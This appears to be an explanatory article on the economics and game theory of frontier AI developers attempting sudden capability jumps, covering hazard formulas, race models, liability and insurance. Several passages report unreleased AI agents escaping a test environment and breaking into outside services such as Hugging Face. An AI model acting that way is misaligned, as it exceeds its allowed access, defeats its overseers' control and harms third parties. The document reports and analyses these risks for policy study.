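# Why AI developers might, or might not, attempt a large and sudden jump in capability despite safety risk

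## What is a large capability jump, and why might it be dangerous?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. They normally improve their systems in steps, training a model, testing it, deploying it, finding its faults and then starting on the next one. A developer could instead attempt a capability jump, meaning an increase in its best system's abilities that is much larger or faster than its recent steps. A successful jump might put the developer far ahead of every rival, but it might also leave it with a system that nobody knows how to test properly or keep under control. A serious enough failure would be a catastrophe, meaning a disaster that harms everyone, including the developers that did not cause it.

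### How developers make a frontier model

The main input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, work on a model begins with collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. In the next stage, pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the model. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and it produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task.

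Post-training takes less compute than pre-training but a lot of human labour. Developers reward useful outputs and penalise bad ones, testing as they go, until the model meets their specification. They then add filters, web access and other software, deploy the system to their own staff or to customers, and keep fixing problems that turn up in use. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Developers use much of the compute early, before anyone can try the finished product, so a developer that plans an unusually large training run (the computation that produces a model) has to commit the money before it knows what the model can do.

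Staff can use a model well before the public can. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wrote in 2026 that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development. Developers release some models only in a reduced form, or not at all. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected developers to keep a large base model to themselves and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs, partly because rivals could otherwise train on those outputs to copy the large model. Among the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, a small sample, half expected developers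 to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. Participants also named the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting about capabilities as pressures against keeping models internal.

A developer's public products therefore give outsiders only a lower bound on its capabilities. A jump could happen inside a company months before anyone else heard of it. Developers also use their strongest systems to build the next generation, which is why *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility, which it acknowledges is speculative, that companies assess internal systems less systematically than released ones and so discover some flaws only when something fails.

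### Steady progress and jumps

There is no agreed threshold for how much progress counts as a jump. Epoch AI, a research group, provides a rough yardstick by combining test results into a single index of model capability. From January 2026, the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on this index, or about four months, which implies progress of about two points a month. Eight points is also roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If a developer's next model gained 24 points in two months, it would have made a year's progress in that time, and most people would readily call that a jump.

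A jump can also be limited to one area. Fist and Khan describe Mythos as a significant jump in cybersecurity skill, but they found mixed evidence on overall progress. Anthropic's own documentation suggested that its Mythos models had set a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

The most direct way to attempt a jump is a much larger training run. Larger runs produced most of the past decade's gains, and developers can draw on scaling laws, which are measured regularities that predict a model's training error from its size, data and compute. Developers can also look for a new method. One recent example is reasoning systems, which work through a problem in explicit intermediate steps before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they brought major gains in mathematics, coding and science, and an experimental OpenAI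 reasoning model, unreleased at the time, reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. A third way is to hand the research to AI systems, in the hope that each generation produces a more capable successor (recursive self-improvement). Fist and Khan write that if this worked well enough, jumps on the scale of Mythos might arrive every week or even every day, but that shortages of compute, diminishing returns or a lack of data could keep progress at its present rate.

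More compute does not guarantee more ability. Training error is a statistical measure, and a lower error does not show which new tasks a model will be able to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used, rather than from size alone. It also warns of an "evaluation gap", in which strong test results overstate how useful a system is in practice. Compute used for research has similar limits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which presents an economic model of AI development, assumes that a developer must quadruple its research compute to double its research speed.

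A new method can also bring a large gain in ability without a matching rise in compute, and some capabilities emerge unpredictably. A developer that attempts a jump does not know in advance how large the jump will be.

### Where the danger comes from

People who study catastrophic risk distinguish state risks, which come from remaining in a given state, from step risks, which come from moving to a new one. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Asteroids pose a state risk because a collision becomes more likely the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them. The total risk from a step need not depend on how long the step takes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of the first superintelligent AI as a step risk, with a single spike in danger.

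Gan, an economist, combines the two in a formula for the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe becomes likely per month, given that none has happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

- F is the capability of the most advanced system. In Gan's scenario it runs from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
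- h(F) is the state hazard: the danger per month of having a system of capability F in existence.
- k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained: the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Multiplying it by speed, the capability gained per month, gives a danger per month.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge, meaning methods for aligning models with their developers' intentions, seeing inside them and testing them. The factor e^(−S) shrinks both dangers in the same proportion. Each addition of 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

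Hazards add up over time. A hazard of 0.01 a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. A cumulative hazard H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), which is about 11 percent in this case.

Suppose that safety knowledge does not improve while a developer moves from one capability level to a higher one. Going twice as fast doubles the step hazard per month but halves the number of months, so the total step hazard depends only on the size of the capability gain. State hazard falls, because the developer spends less time at each intermediate level. On these assumptions, a sudden jump is no more dangerous than a slow rise to the same level, and may be slightly safer.

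A large jump takes away time for S to grow. A slower developer reaches each level of capability knowing more about how to make it safe, so the formula's case for going slowly depends on how much safety research achieves per month. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, set this monthly productivity to zero and found that slower development then increased the danger at every level of research effort. Nobody has measured the true productivity. Gan's numbers are illustrative and fitted to the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

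The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if danger depends only on the level of technology, and if later levels eventually become safe, leaping over a dangerous stretch raises the chance of long-run survival. A newer version of the paper (2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But the 2024 argument concerns a balanced acceleration, in which protective technologies advance as quickly as dangerous ones. A single developer's jump advances AI capability but leaves most of the world's defences where they were.

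### Why one big step might be worse than several small ones

A large jump in capability is more dangerous than a series of smaller steps to the same level only if something happens between the steps that reduces the danger, or if the danger of a step grows faster than its size.

A careful developer tests its models between steps. For example, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks had exposed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. The company paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. A developer that went straight on to a far stronger model would have had the same gaps in its testing.

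The danger might also grow faster than the size of the jump. Most of the developers' tests and safeguards should still work on a model slightly stronger than one they already understand, but many may fail at once on a much stronger model, and the failures may compound. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for something close to this with an exponent on speed, ζ (zeta), whose value they leave open. When ζ equals 1, introducing several new technologies at once is as risky as introducing them one after another. It is riskier when ζ is above 1 and safer when ζ is below 1.

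A small example with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on these assumptions. In the example, the full distance carries a step hazard of 0.40 before any new safety knowledge, and state hazard is 0.005 a month. One developer covers the distance in a single jump. Another takes four equal steps, with three months of testing after each of the first three, and each round of testing reduces all later hazard by a quarter. (In Gan's scenario, safety research removes 8.3 percent a month, or a little under a quarter over three months.) The steps themselves take no time, and each round of testing lowers hazard only after the round ends.

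| Plan | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One jump | 0.40 | 33% |
| Four steps, no testing | 0.40 | 33% |
| Four steps with testing | 0.31 | 27% |
| Four steps with testing that teaches nothing | 0.45 | 36% |
| Four steps, no testing, if danger rises with the square of step size | 0.10 | 10% |

Testing helps here only because it yields knowledge and waiting is fairly safe. If state hazard were above about 1.8 percent a month, the jump would be safer. This comparison counts only the risk before the developer reaches the top capability level. A developer that jumps gets there nine months sooner, so if its system stays dangerous once built, the risk during those nine months should be counted too. Moving faster then no longer reduces the risk from state hazard, and probably increases it, because a stronger system is likely to be more dangerous per month than a weaker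 one.

A developer might hope to jump first and do the safety work afterwards. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which considers only the interests of people now alive, finds that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. This works only if the system does little harm during the pause. But in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside services, according to Fist and Khan. In a statement quoted by Constellation Research that August, OpenAI accepted that stronger models are more dangerous to build and test, even inside the company.

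### Money and safety

A developer attempting such a jump gambles with both money and safety. The training run may use chips for months and produce a model barely better than the last, in which case most of the investment is lost. The safety risk arises if the run succeeds, because losing control of a model matters only if the model is powerful. Investors bear most of the financial loss, whereas a catastrophe would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

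Greater confidence that a run will work lowers the financial risk but raises the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the 33 percent chance of catastrophe from the single jump above applies only if the run works. A developer that gives the run a 30 percent chance of working faces a 70 percent chance of wasting its money and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If better evidence raises its estimate to 90 percent, the chance of wasting its money falls to 10 percent and the chance of catastrophe rises to 30 percent. A board that considered only whether the run was likely to work would find it much more attractive.

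## What does a developer gain and lose by jumping ahead?

A developer deciding whether to attempt a jump has to estimate how much success would be worth as well as how likely it is. Suppose for now that no rival reacts to its choice. The developer compares what it would gain from being far ahead with what it would lose if the run failed or the resulting system caused harm. Many of the gains shrink as rivals catch up, and the developer would bear only a small part of the largest losses.

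### What a lead is worth

A first-mover advantage is the lasting extra benefit of getting somewhere first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several ways it could arise in AI. People who use a model correct its mistakes and reveal what they want from it. The developer can train on this data to improve the model, which attracts more users. Unusual and specialised requests are especially valuable because developers can't easily predict them. The advantage is weaker if rivals can collect similar data, or if a model soon learns all it can from its users.

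A developer that jumped ahead could also sign up customers while nobody else had anything as good, and some of them would stay after rivals had caught up. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, may spend months learning a company's habits and working with its other software. A customer that switches suppliers has to start this process again.

Each generation of frontier models costs more than the last, so a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. The company with the most revenue and the most confident investors may be able to pay for the next training run when others can't. Investors already pay heavily for a company's expected position in the market. Trout (2025) estimated in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that OpenAI's valuation in March 2025 was about 75 times its last annual revenue, and Anthropic's about 30 times.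 A visible jump in capability could attract new funding well before it attracted many customers. It could also attract researchers, since California does not enforce non-compete clauses and staff there can move to whichever company has the best models and the most compute.

The most important gain from a jump is faster research. A laboratory with better internal models than its competitors can develop the next version faster, which then speeds up work on the one after that. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and its models make its research 1.5 times as fast as a follower's. Over the next year, the leader makes 18 months of ordinary progress while the follower makes 12, so the gap grows from 3 months to 9. This assumes that the follower never speeds up. The table compares this case with one in which the follower gets the same boost once it reaches the level from which the leader started.

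| Time elapsed | Gap if the follower never speeds up | Gap if the follower gets the same boost |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 months of ordinary progress | 3 months |
| 3 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| 24 months | 15 months | 4.5 months |

In the right-hand column, the follower reaches each level three calendar months after the leader. The gap in ability has grown only because three months now contain more progress. Faster research therefore lengthens the leader's head start only if something else, such as a shortage of chips, holds the follower back. A three-month head start could still matter a great deal if research sped up enough. At ten times the speed, three months would contain two and a half years of ordinary progress.

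A developer would struggle to get all these gains at once. It needs to release a model to gain revenue, user data and loyal customers, but releasing it also gives rivals a tool that may speed up their research.

### The fear that a rival state will get there first

Besides the commercial gains, American politicians see a national one. They argue that if American companies slow down, a Chinese developer will build the most powerful systems first. The White House's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", makes global dominance its main goal. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

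The argument for jumping ahead rests largely on the possibility that AI systems could improve so quickly that the first country to have them would gain a decisive military advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts worry AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. Either would undermine the enemy's nuclear deterrent. On this view, an American developer that holds back for safety only lets a less trustworthy government get such systems first.

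Whether that is a good reason to attempt a jump depends partly on how close the rival is. Epoch AI found a gap of about four months between the best downloadable and the best closed models, which is a rough guide because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest downloadable models. Similarly, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. Neither comparison covers unreleased models, and copying a known ability is easier than finding a new one.

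If the American lead is about four months, an American developer could test a new model for three months and still be a month ahead of its Chinese rivals, but it would lose the lead if it tested for a year. Competition between countries is therefore a reason against a long pause by one country alone. It gives the leader little reason to skip ordinary testing, and even less reason to attempt a sudden jump when steady progress would keep it ahead.

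Chips probably matter more for leaping ahead than for catching up. Arbel and Tokson write that, before o1, much of the American lead rested on access to chips, data and capital. Reasoning methods then made algorithms more important. Chinese laboratories could innovate in algorithms, and pressure to use compute efficiently may have helped them. A developer short of chips would struggle to jump ahead through a much larger training run, though it might still find a new method. Over a longer period, electricity and industrial capacity may become the main limits, and China may have the advantage there.

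Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. American haste could change this, since each country's investment in military AI can look like a threat to the other. They also point out that building superintelligence first is worth little if the winner loses control of it. Even a system that stays under control might not bring dominance. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents, and many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI system could attack.

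Most of any national benefit would go to the state rather than to the company that took the risk. But the company can cite competition with China to ask for lighter regulation, as industry lobbyists did when they argued for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Arbel and Tokson suspect that the race also gives some laboratories a convenient excuse to give safety a lower priority.

### Why leads leak away

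Arbel and Tokson doubt that a country's or company's lead in AI lasts. They argue that a leader's acceleration often helps its competitors catch up. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, a model Meta had released for anyone to download. Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

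Rivals can also copy abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on the leader's outputs. Anthropic has said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to distill its models. Hackers have stolen data from at least one major AI company, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs.

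Even secrecy about methods gives limited protection. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but releasing it showed that extra computation at the time of use could bring large gains. Competitors then assigned researchers to a goal they knew was reachable. A developer that made a successful jump and released the result would help its rivals in the same way. They would also spend less than the leader, because they could avoid some of its failed experiments and because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls as methods improve.

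AI development also has no clear end point, unlike the space race, which ended when astronauts landed on the Moon, so a developer that reaches some level first has to keep improving to stay ahead. Customers care about price, speed and reliability as well as ability, and many treat models as interchangeable. Arbel and Tokson accept that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether some company will eventually gain a lasting advantage. They think recursive self-improvement may be an exception, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to slow it down. Competitors could then catch up after their own systems began improving themselves. Catching up depends on the leader's progress slowing down. In the right-hand column of the table, where the leader's boost never fades, the follower stops falling further behind but does not close the gap.

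Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. An AI developer's lead in data centres and power supply resembles these more than a lead in algorithms does, so a jump from a much larger training run should be harder to copy quickly than one from a clever idea. Rivals could still close part of the gap through distillation, which means training their own models on the leading model's outputs.

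Jumping ahead is more likely to bring a developer commercial gains than permanent dominance. The developer keeps what it earns while it has the lead to itself, and customers who have built their work around its systems may stay for years. A four-month lead could be worth billions of dollars to a large company, and the extra revenue would help pay for the next training run. To expect permanent dominance, a developer must also believe that it can keep its jump secret, or that research will accelerate so much that a lead of a few months is enough.

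### What failure costs the company

A failed training run wastes money and researchers' time, but the losses from a run that succeeds and then causes harm are harder to predict.

Customers give developers a fairly strong reason to fix ordinary faults. A model that invents facts is hard to use in a bank or a hospital, so a developer that fixed the problem would win business from its rivals. Trout argues that competition therefore encourages a good deal of safety work on frequent, visible failures, but much less on rare catastrophes. A company that spends heavily to prevent a disaster that may never happen has little to show its customers. If the disaster did happen, the public might turn against the whole industry, as it turned against nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which would damage rivals' reputations as well as that of the company responsible.

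A developer that takes safety risks could lose staff, whose knowledge is one of an AI company's main assets. But staff may not always leave because of recklessness. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to move to Microsoft in protest at the board's removal of chief executive Sam Altman. Employees with valuable shares may object to caution as strongly as others object to risk.

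### Harm larger than the company

Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what it owns. Suppose a developer worth 1 trillion dollars causes 10 trillion dollars of harm. Its shareholders can lose their investment but normally owe nothing more, so the company bears at most a tenth of the damage and other people bear the rest. Once harm passes 1 trillion dollars, the owners lose no more money if the disaster gets worse. Lawyers call a company in this position "judgment-proof".

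A tenth is probably too high. Much of a developer's market value is expected future profits, which might vanish after a catastrophe. Trout notes that the smaller AI companies' assets were mostly software, brands and skilled people, and creditors would struggle to turn those into cash.

Choi and colleagues show how this changes a developer's decision. In the simplest version of their model, a single company decides once whether to release a system. A safe system earns it a profit, which they set equal to 1, and gives customers a benefit C. An unsafe system causes harm D, of which the company pays L. If λ (lambda) is the probability that the system is unsafe, the company gains from releasing it when

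(1 − λ) − λL > 0, or λ < 1 / (1 + L).

Counting everyone's gains and losses, release is worthwhile when

λ < (1 + C) / (1 + C + D).

Suppose releasing a system would earn a company 100 billion dollars in profit and benefit its customers by 400 billion, but could cause 10 trillion in harm, of which the company could pay only 1 trillion. In units of the profit, C is 4, D is 100 and L is 10. The company would accept a danger of up to 9.1 percent, but society as a whole would benefit from release only if the danger were below 4.8 percent.

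If the company had to pay for all the harm, its limit would fall to 1 percent. That is too cautious on these assumptions, because customers would receive most of the benefit. The two limits would match if the company's liability were D / (1 + C), which here is 2 trillion dollars, a fifth of the harm but still twice what the company has.

The company has some reason to test first because its own money is at stake. Choi and colleagues extend the model to two periods, in which the company can release at once or spend the first period testing. If the two periods matter equally and tests catch 90 percent of unsafe systems, the company in this example would release immediately only when the danger was below 10 percent. Between 10 and 50 percent, it would test first and release only if the tests found nothing. If tests catch fewer than half of unsafe systems, the company would gain nothing by waiting,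 and it would release immediately whenever the danger was no more than 16.7 percent.

Those limits are higher than 9.1 percent because, in the model, the company treats early release as an experiment and can withdraw an unsafe system after one period, preventing further harm. This may not be possible after a large jump, and a developer that could not withdraw the system would not benefit from such an experiment. The model also assumes that the danger begins at release, although a much stronger system might cause harm while still inside the company.

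### What the law would actually charge

The fines developers now face are tiny compared with these figures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. State laws of this kind cap liability for incidents at 1 to 3 million dollars, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. These caps apply to penalties for breaking the laws themselves, and victims could still sue for damages on other grounds. But a 3-million-dollar fine is about 1 percent of the cost of a 300-million-dollar training run, so fines alone would hardly affect a decision to attempt one.

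California's lawsuit against OpenAI might cost more. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over the company's testing practices, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It seeks 2,500 dollars from each of two defendants for every proven violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, along with restitution and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total 400,000 dollars. If it instead counted each misled customer as a violation, a million violations would cost the two defendants 5 billion dollars.

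Losing the profits would remove some of the reward for taking the risk, if the state could show which profits came from the conduct. The court could also order OpenAI to change how it develops models, which is a main aim of the suit according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An order that delayed development by several months might cost a frontier developer far more than the penalties. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

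The draft SAFE AI Act goes further. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That would seem to cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, gives more prominence to civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The bill has one Republican sponsor and is not law. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. A developer that jumped ahead before then would face little under the bill beyond the emergency powers, which would start almost at once.

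| Source of cost | Status in December 2026 | Possible cost | Share of a 1-trillion-dollar company |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act | SB 53 in force, RAISE from January 2027 | 1 to 3 million dollars | At most 0.0003% |
| California suit, at 80 violations for each defendant | Awaiting judgment | 400,000 dollars, plus restitution and profits | 0.00004%, before restitution and profits |
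| SAFE AI Act's liability clause | Draft bill | Damages for harm to third parties | Potentially everything it owns |

Other proposals would give developers reasons both for and against jumping ahead. A July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, set a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day for breaching an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A company that ignored one order for a year would owe up to $3.65 billion, and wilful violations would be crimes. Trahan has also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill for strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove that a developer had been careless. The bill would also cancel contracts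 that shift a frontier developer's liability to others.

OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would limit lawsuits against AI developers over harms such as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill would protect only developers that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

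Heavier liability would make a developer more careful about harms it could pay for. It would have much less effect on harms too large for the developer to pay for, because courts can't collect money that a bankrupt company doesn't have. Liability may also discourage companies from looking for problems, since their own test results could become evidence against them. California alleges that OpenAI withheld detailed information about its incidents from investigators, as Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability after the fact inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, because society relies so heavily on developers to discover and understand the risks. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance.

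### Whether insurance could close the gap

Insurance lets a company pay for more harm than its own assets would cover, but commercial insurers can't cover a 10-trillion-dollar catastrophe. Trout puts the most any one company can buy at about 20 billion dollars, or 0.2 percent of that amount. The combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers was about 1.1 trillion dollars. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit what an insurer pays for any single claim. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

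An insurer might still reduce the danger by inspecting a developer's safeguards, charging more for risky plans and refusing to cover the worst of them. But an insured company has less of its own money at stake and may take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund the research, thinks insurers' supervision could outweigh moral hazard for catastrophic risks if governments required developers to buy the right kind of cover.

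Trout would prefer a specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to check their plans. The rules would ban pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because these would leave the risk with that company. Trout does not expect the specialised insurer to form without government intervention.

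For harms too large for any private insurer, Trout has proposed that the state act as insurer of last resort and charge developers in advance, so that it doesn't have to collect from a bankrupt company. In the earlier example, the harm exceeds the company's assets by 9 trillion dollars. If a jump carried a 1 percent chance of causing that harm, a fair premium would be 90 billion dollars, nearly all of the 100-billion-dollar profit. At 0.1 percent, the premium would be 9 billion dollars, and the jump would still look attractive. The premium would work like a tax on risk, but nobody can yet estimate that risk well enough to set the rate with confidence.

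Trout at first expected the main problem to be that companies would be unable to pay for a major accident, but came to think that other pressures matter at least as much. In 2025 the largest technology companies could clearly have survived a liability of 20 billion dollars, although several AI start-ups probably could not have. Trout doubts that Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently even if their companies had to hold 80 billion dollars in cash against such an accident, and gives more weight to AI leaders' belief that whoever wins the race will decide humanity's future.

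## Why would developers race if each would prefer to go slower?

A developer considering a jump can compare the gains with its own losses, but if it has rivals, it must also consider what happens if it holds back and they don't. Under some conditions, attempting a dangerous jump is then the best choice for each developer, even though all of them would prefer that nobody attempted one.

### Two developers and one prize

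Suppose two equally capable developers are each deciding whether to race, meaning to attempt a capability jump before anyone knows how to make it safe. If neither races, both continue in ordinary steps and each gets a payoff of 0. If a jump succeeds, the winner gains 100 and the other developer gets nothing. If there is a catastrophe, each loses 200, whoever caused it, and neither gains the 100. The chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if one developer races and 40 percent if both do. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

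- A developer that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so it expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = +10.
- A developer that stays out while its rival races can't win but still shares the danger, so it expects −0.3 × 200 = −60.
- If both race, each has a 30 percent chance of winning safely and a 40 percent chance of suffering a catastrophe, so each expects 0.3 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −50.

| | Second developer holds back | Second developer races |
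|---|---|---|
| **First developer holds back** | 0 each | First −60, second +10 |
| **First developer races** | First +10, second −60 | −50 each |

If the first developer expects its rival to hold back, it gets +10 by racing and 0 by holding back. If it expects its rival to race, it gets −50 by racing and −60 by holding back. Racing is better for each developer whatever the other does, so both race and each expects to lose 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to hold back would not be enough by itself, since each developer would gain 10 by breaking it.

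Each developer judges the danger correctly but ignores how its decision affects the other. When the second developer joins the race, it gains 10 and makes its rival worse off by 60. Of that 60, 40 comes from reducing the rival's chance at the prize and 20 from the added danger of catastrophe. The 20 is a hazard externality, the part of the danger from a developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore does not count.

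Gan separates these two forces in a model of three slightly impatient developers, who discount future gains by 0.25 percent a month. Because each counts only a third of the danger its speed creates for the group, it would accept another month's delay only if that lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0075, three times the discount rate. At the racing speed Gan assumes, another month would lower it by 0.083. Impatience and the externality therefore aren't enough to explain why anyone would go that fast, and the rest of the explanation has to be the contest for the prize. At that speed, the developers go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited the speed of all three, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 percent.

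Gan set the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce the assumed racing speed. The result therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but not how strong it is.

### More rivals, and what they know about each other

With more than two developers, the danger also depends on how much skill matters and on what the developers know. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the first formal models of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

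If a team succeeds, it gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A disaster gives everyone 0. At e = 0, teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

In the simplest case, teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

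s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or dislike them more. They take more when μ is large, because differences in skill then matter more than anything a team could gain by cutting corners.

The table applies the paper's formulas with μ set to 2. At that value, the largest possible gap in capability between two teams is worth twice as much as the advantage a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

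| Chance of disaster when teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In the model, the race generally becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team can keep only as much safety as its lead allows before the second team finds it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. At e = 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster. The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. But when both skill and enmity matter little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

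Enmity has a large effect on these figures. At e = 1, losing the race is as bad as dying, which is a strange assumption for a company that would only lose a market. If e is 0.1 and there are two teams, the chance of disaster is about 10 percent when teams know only their own capability and 5 percent when they know everyone's. Another weakness is that the model assumes every team is already in the race and none can leave, so it can explain how carefully teams race but not why they enter.

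The effect of adding rivals is less settled than the table suggests. Even in this model, extra teams can reduce the danger if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner who took big risks. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found a more general exception. In Polborn's model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and a catastrophe happens if the least restricted system crosses an unknown threshold. Any developer stricter than the loosest one can relax its rules to that level and become more competitive without adding danger, so all of them end up at the same level. Whether they can stay there depends on the developer that values winning most.

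Relaxing restrictions slightly is less likely to decide the winner when there are many competitors. The benefit of doing so is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers, which gives 0.25 for two developers and 0.16 for five. Two rivals are therefore the worst case if the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. But Polborn also found that if a slight technical edge is decisive enough, developers will drop all restrictions even for a trivial prize.

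In Gan's model, by contrast, adding developers makes each one race harder. If each new developer also adds a full share of danger, developers may each slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Polborn counts only the danger of the least restricted system, so a new developer that copies the others adds no danger. Frontier AI companies training similar models might share the same flaw, but each could also lose control of its system in a different way. The second possibility makes extra developers more dangerous than in Polborn's model.

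### Splitting a budget between speed and safety

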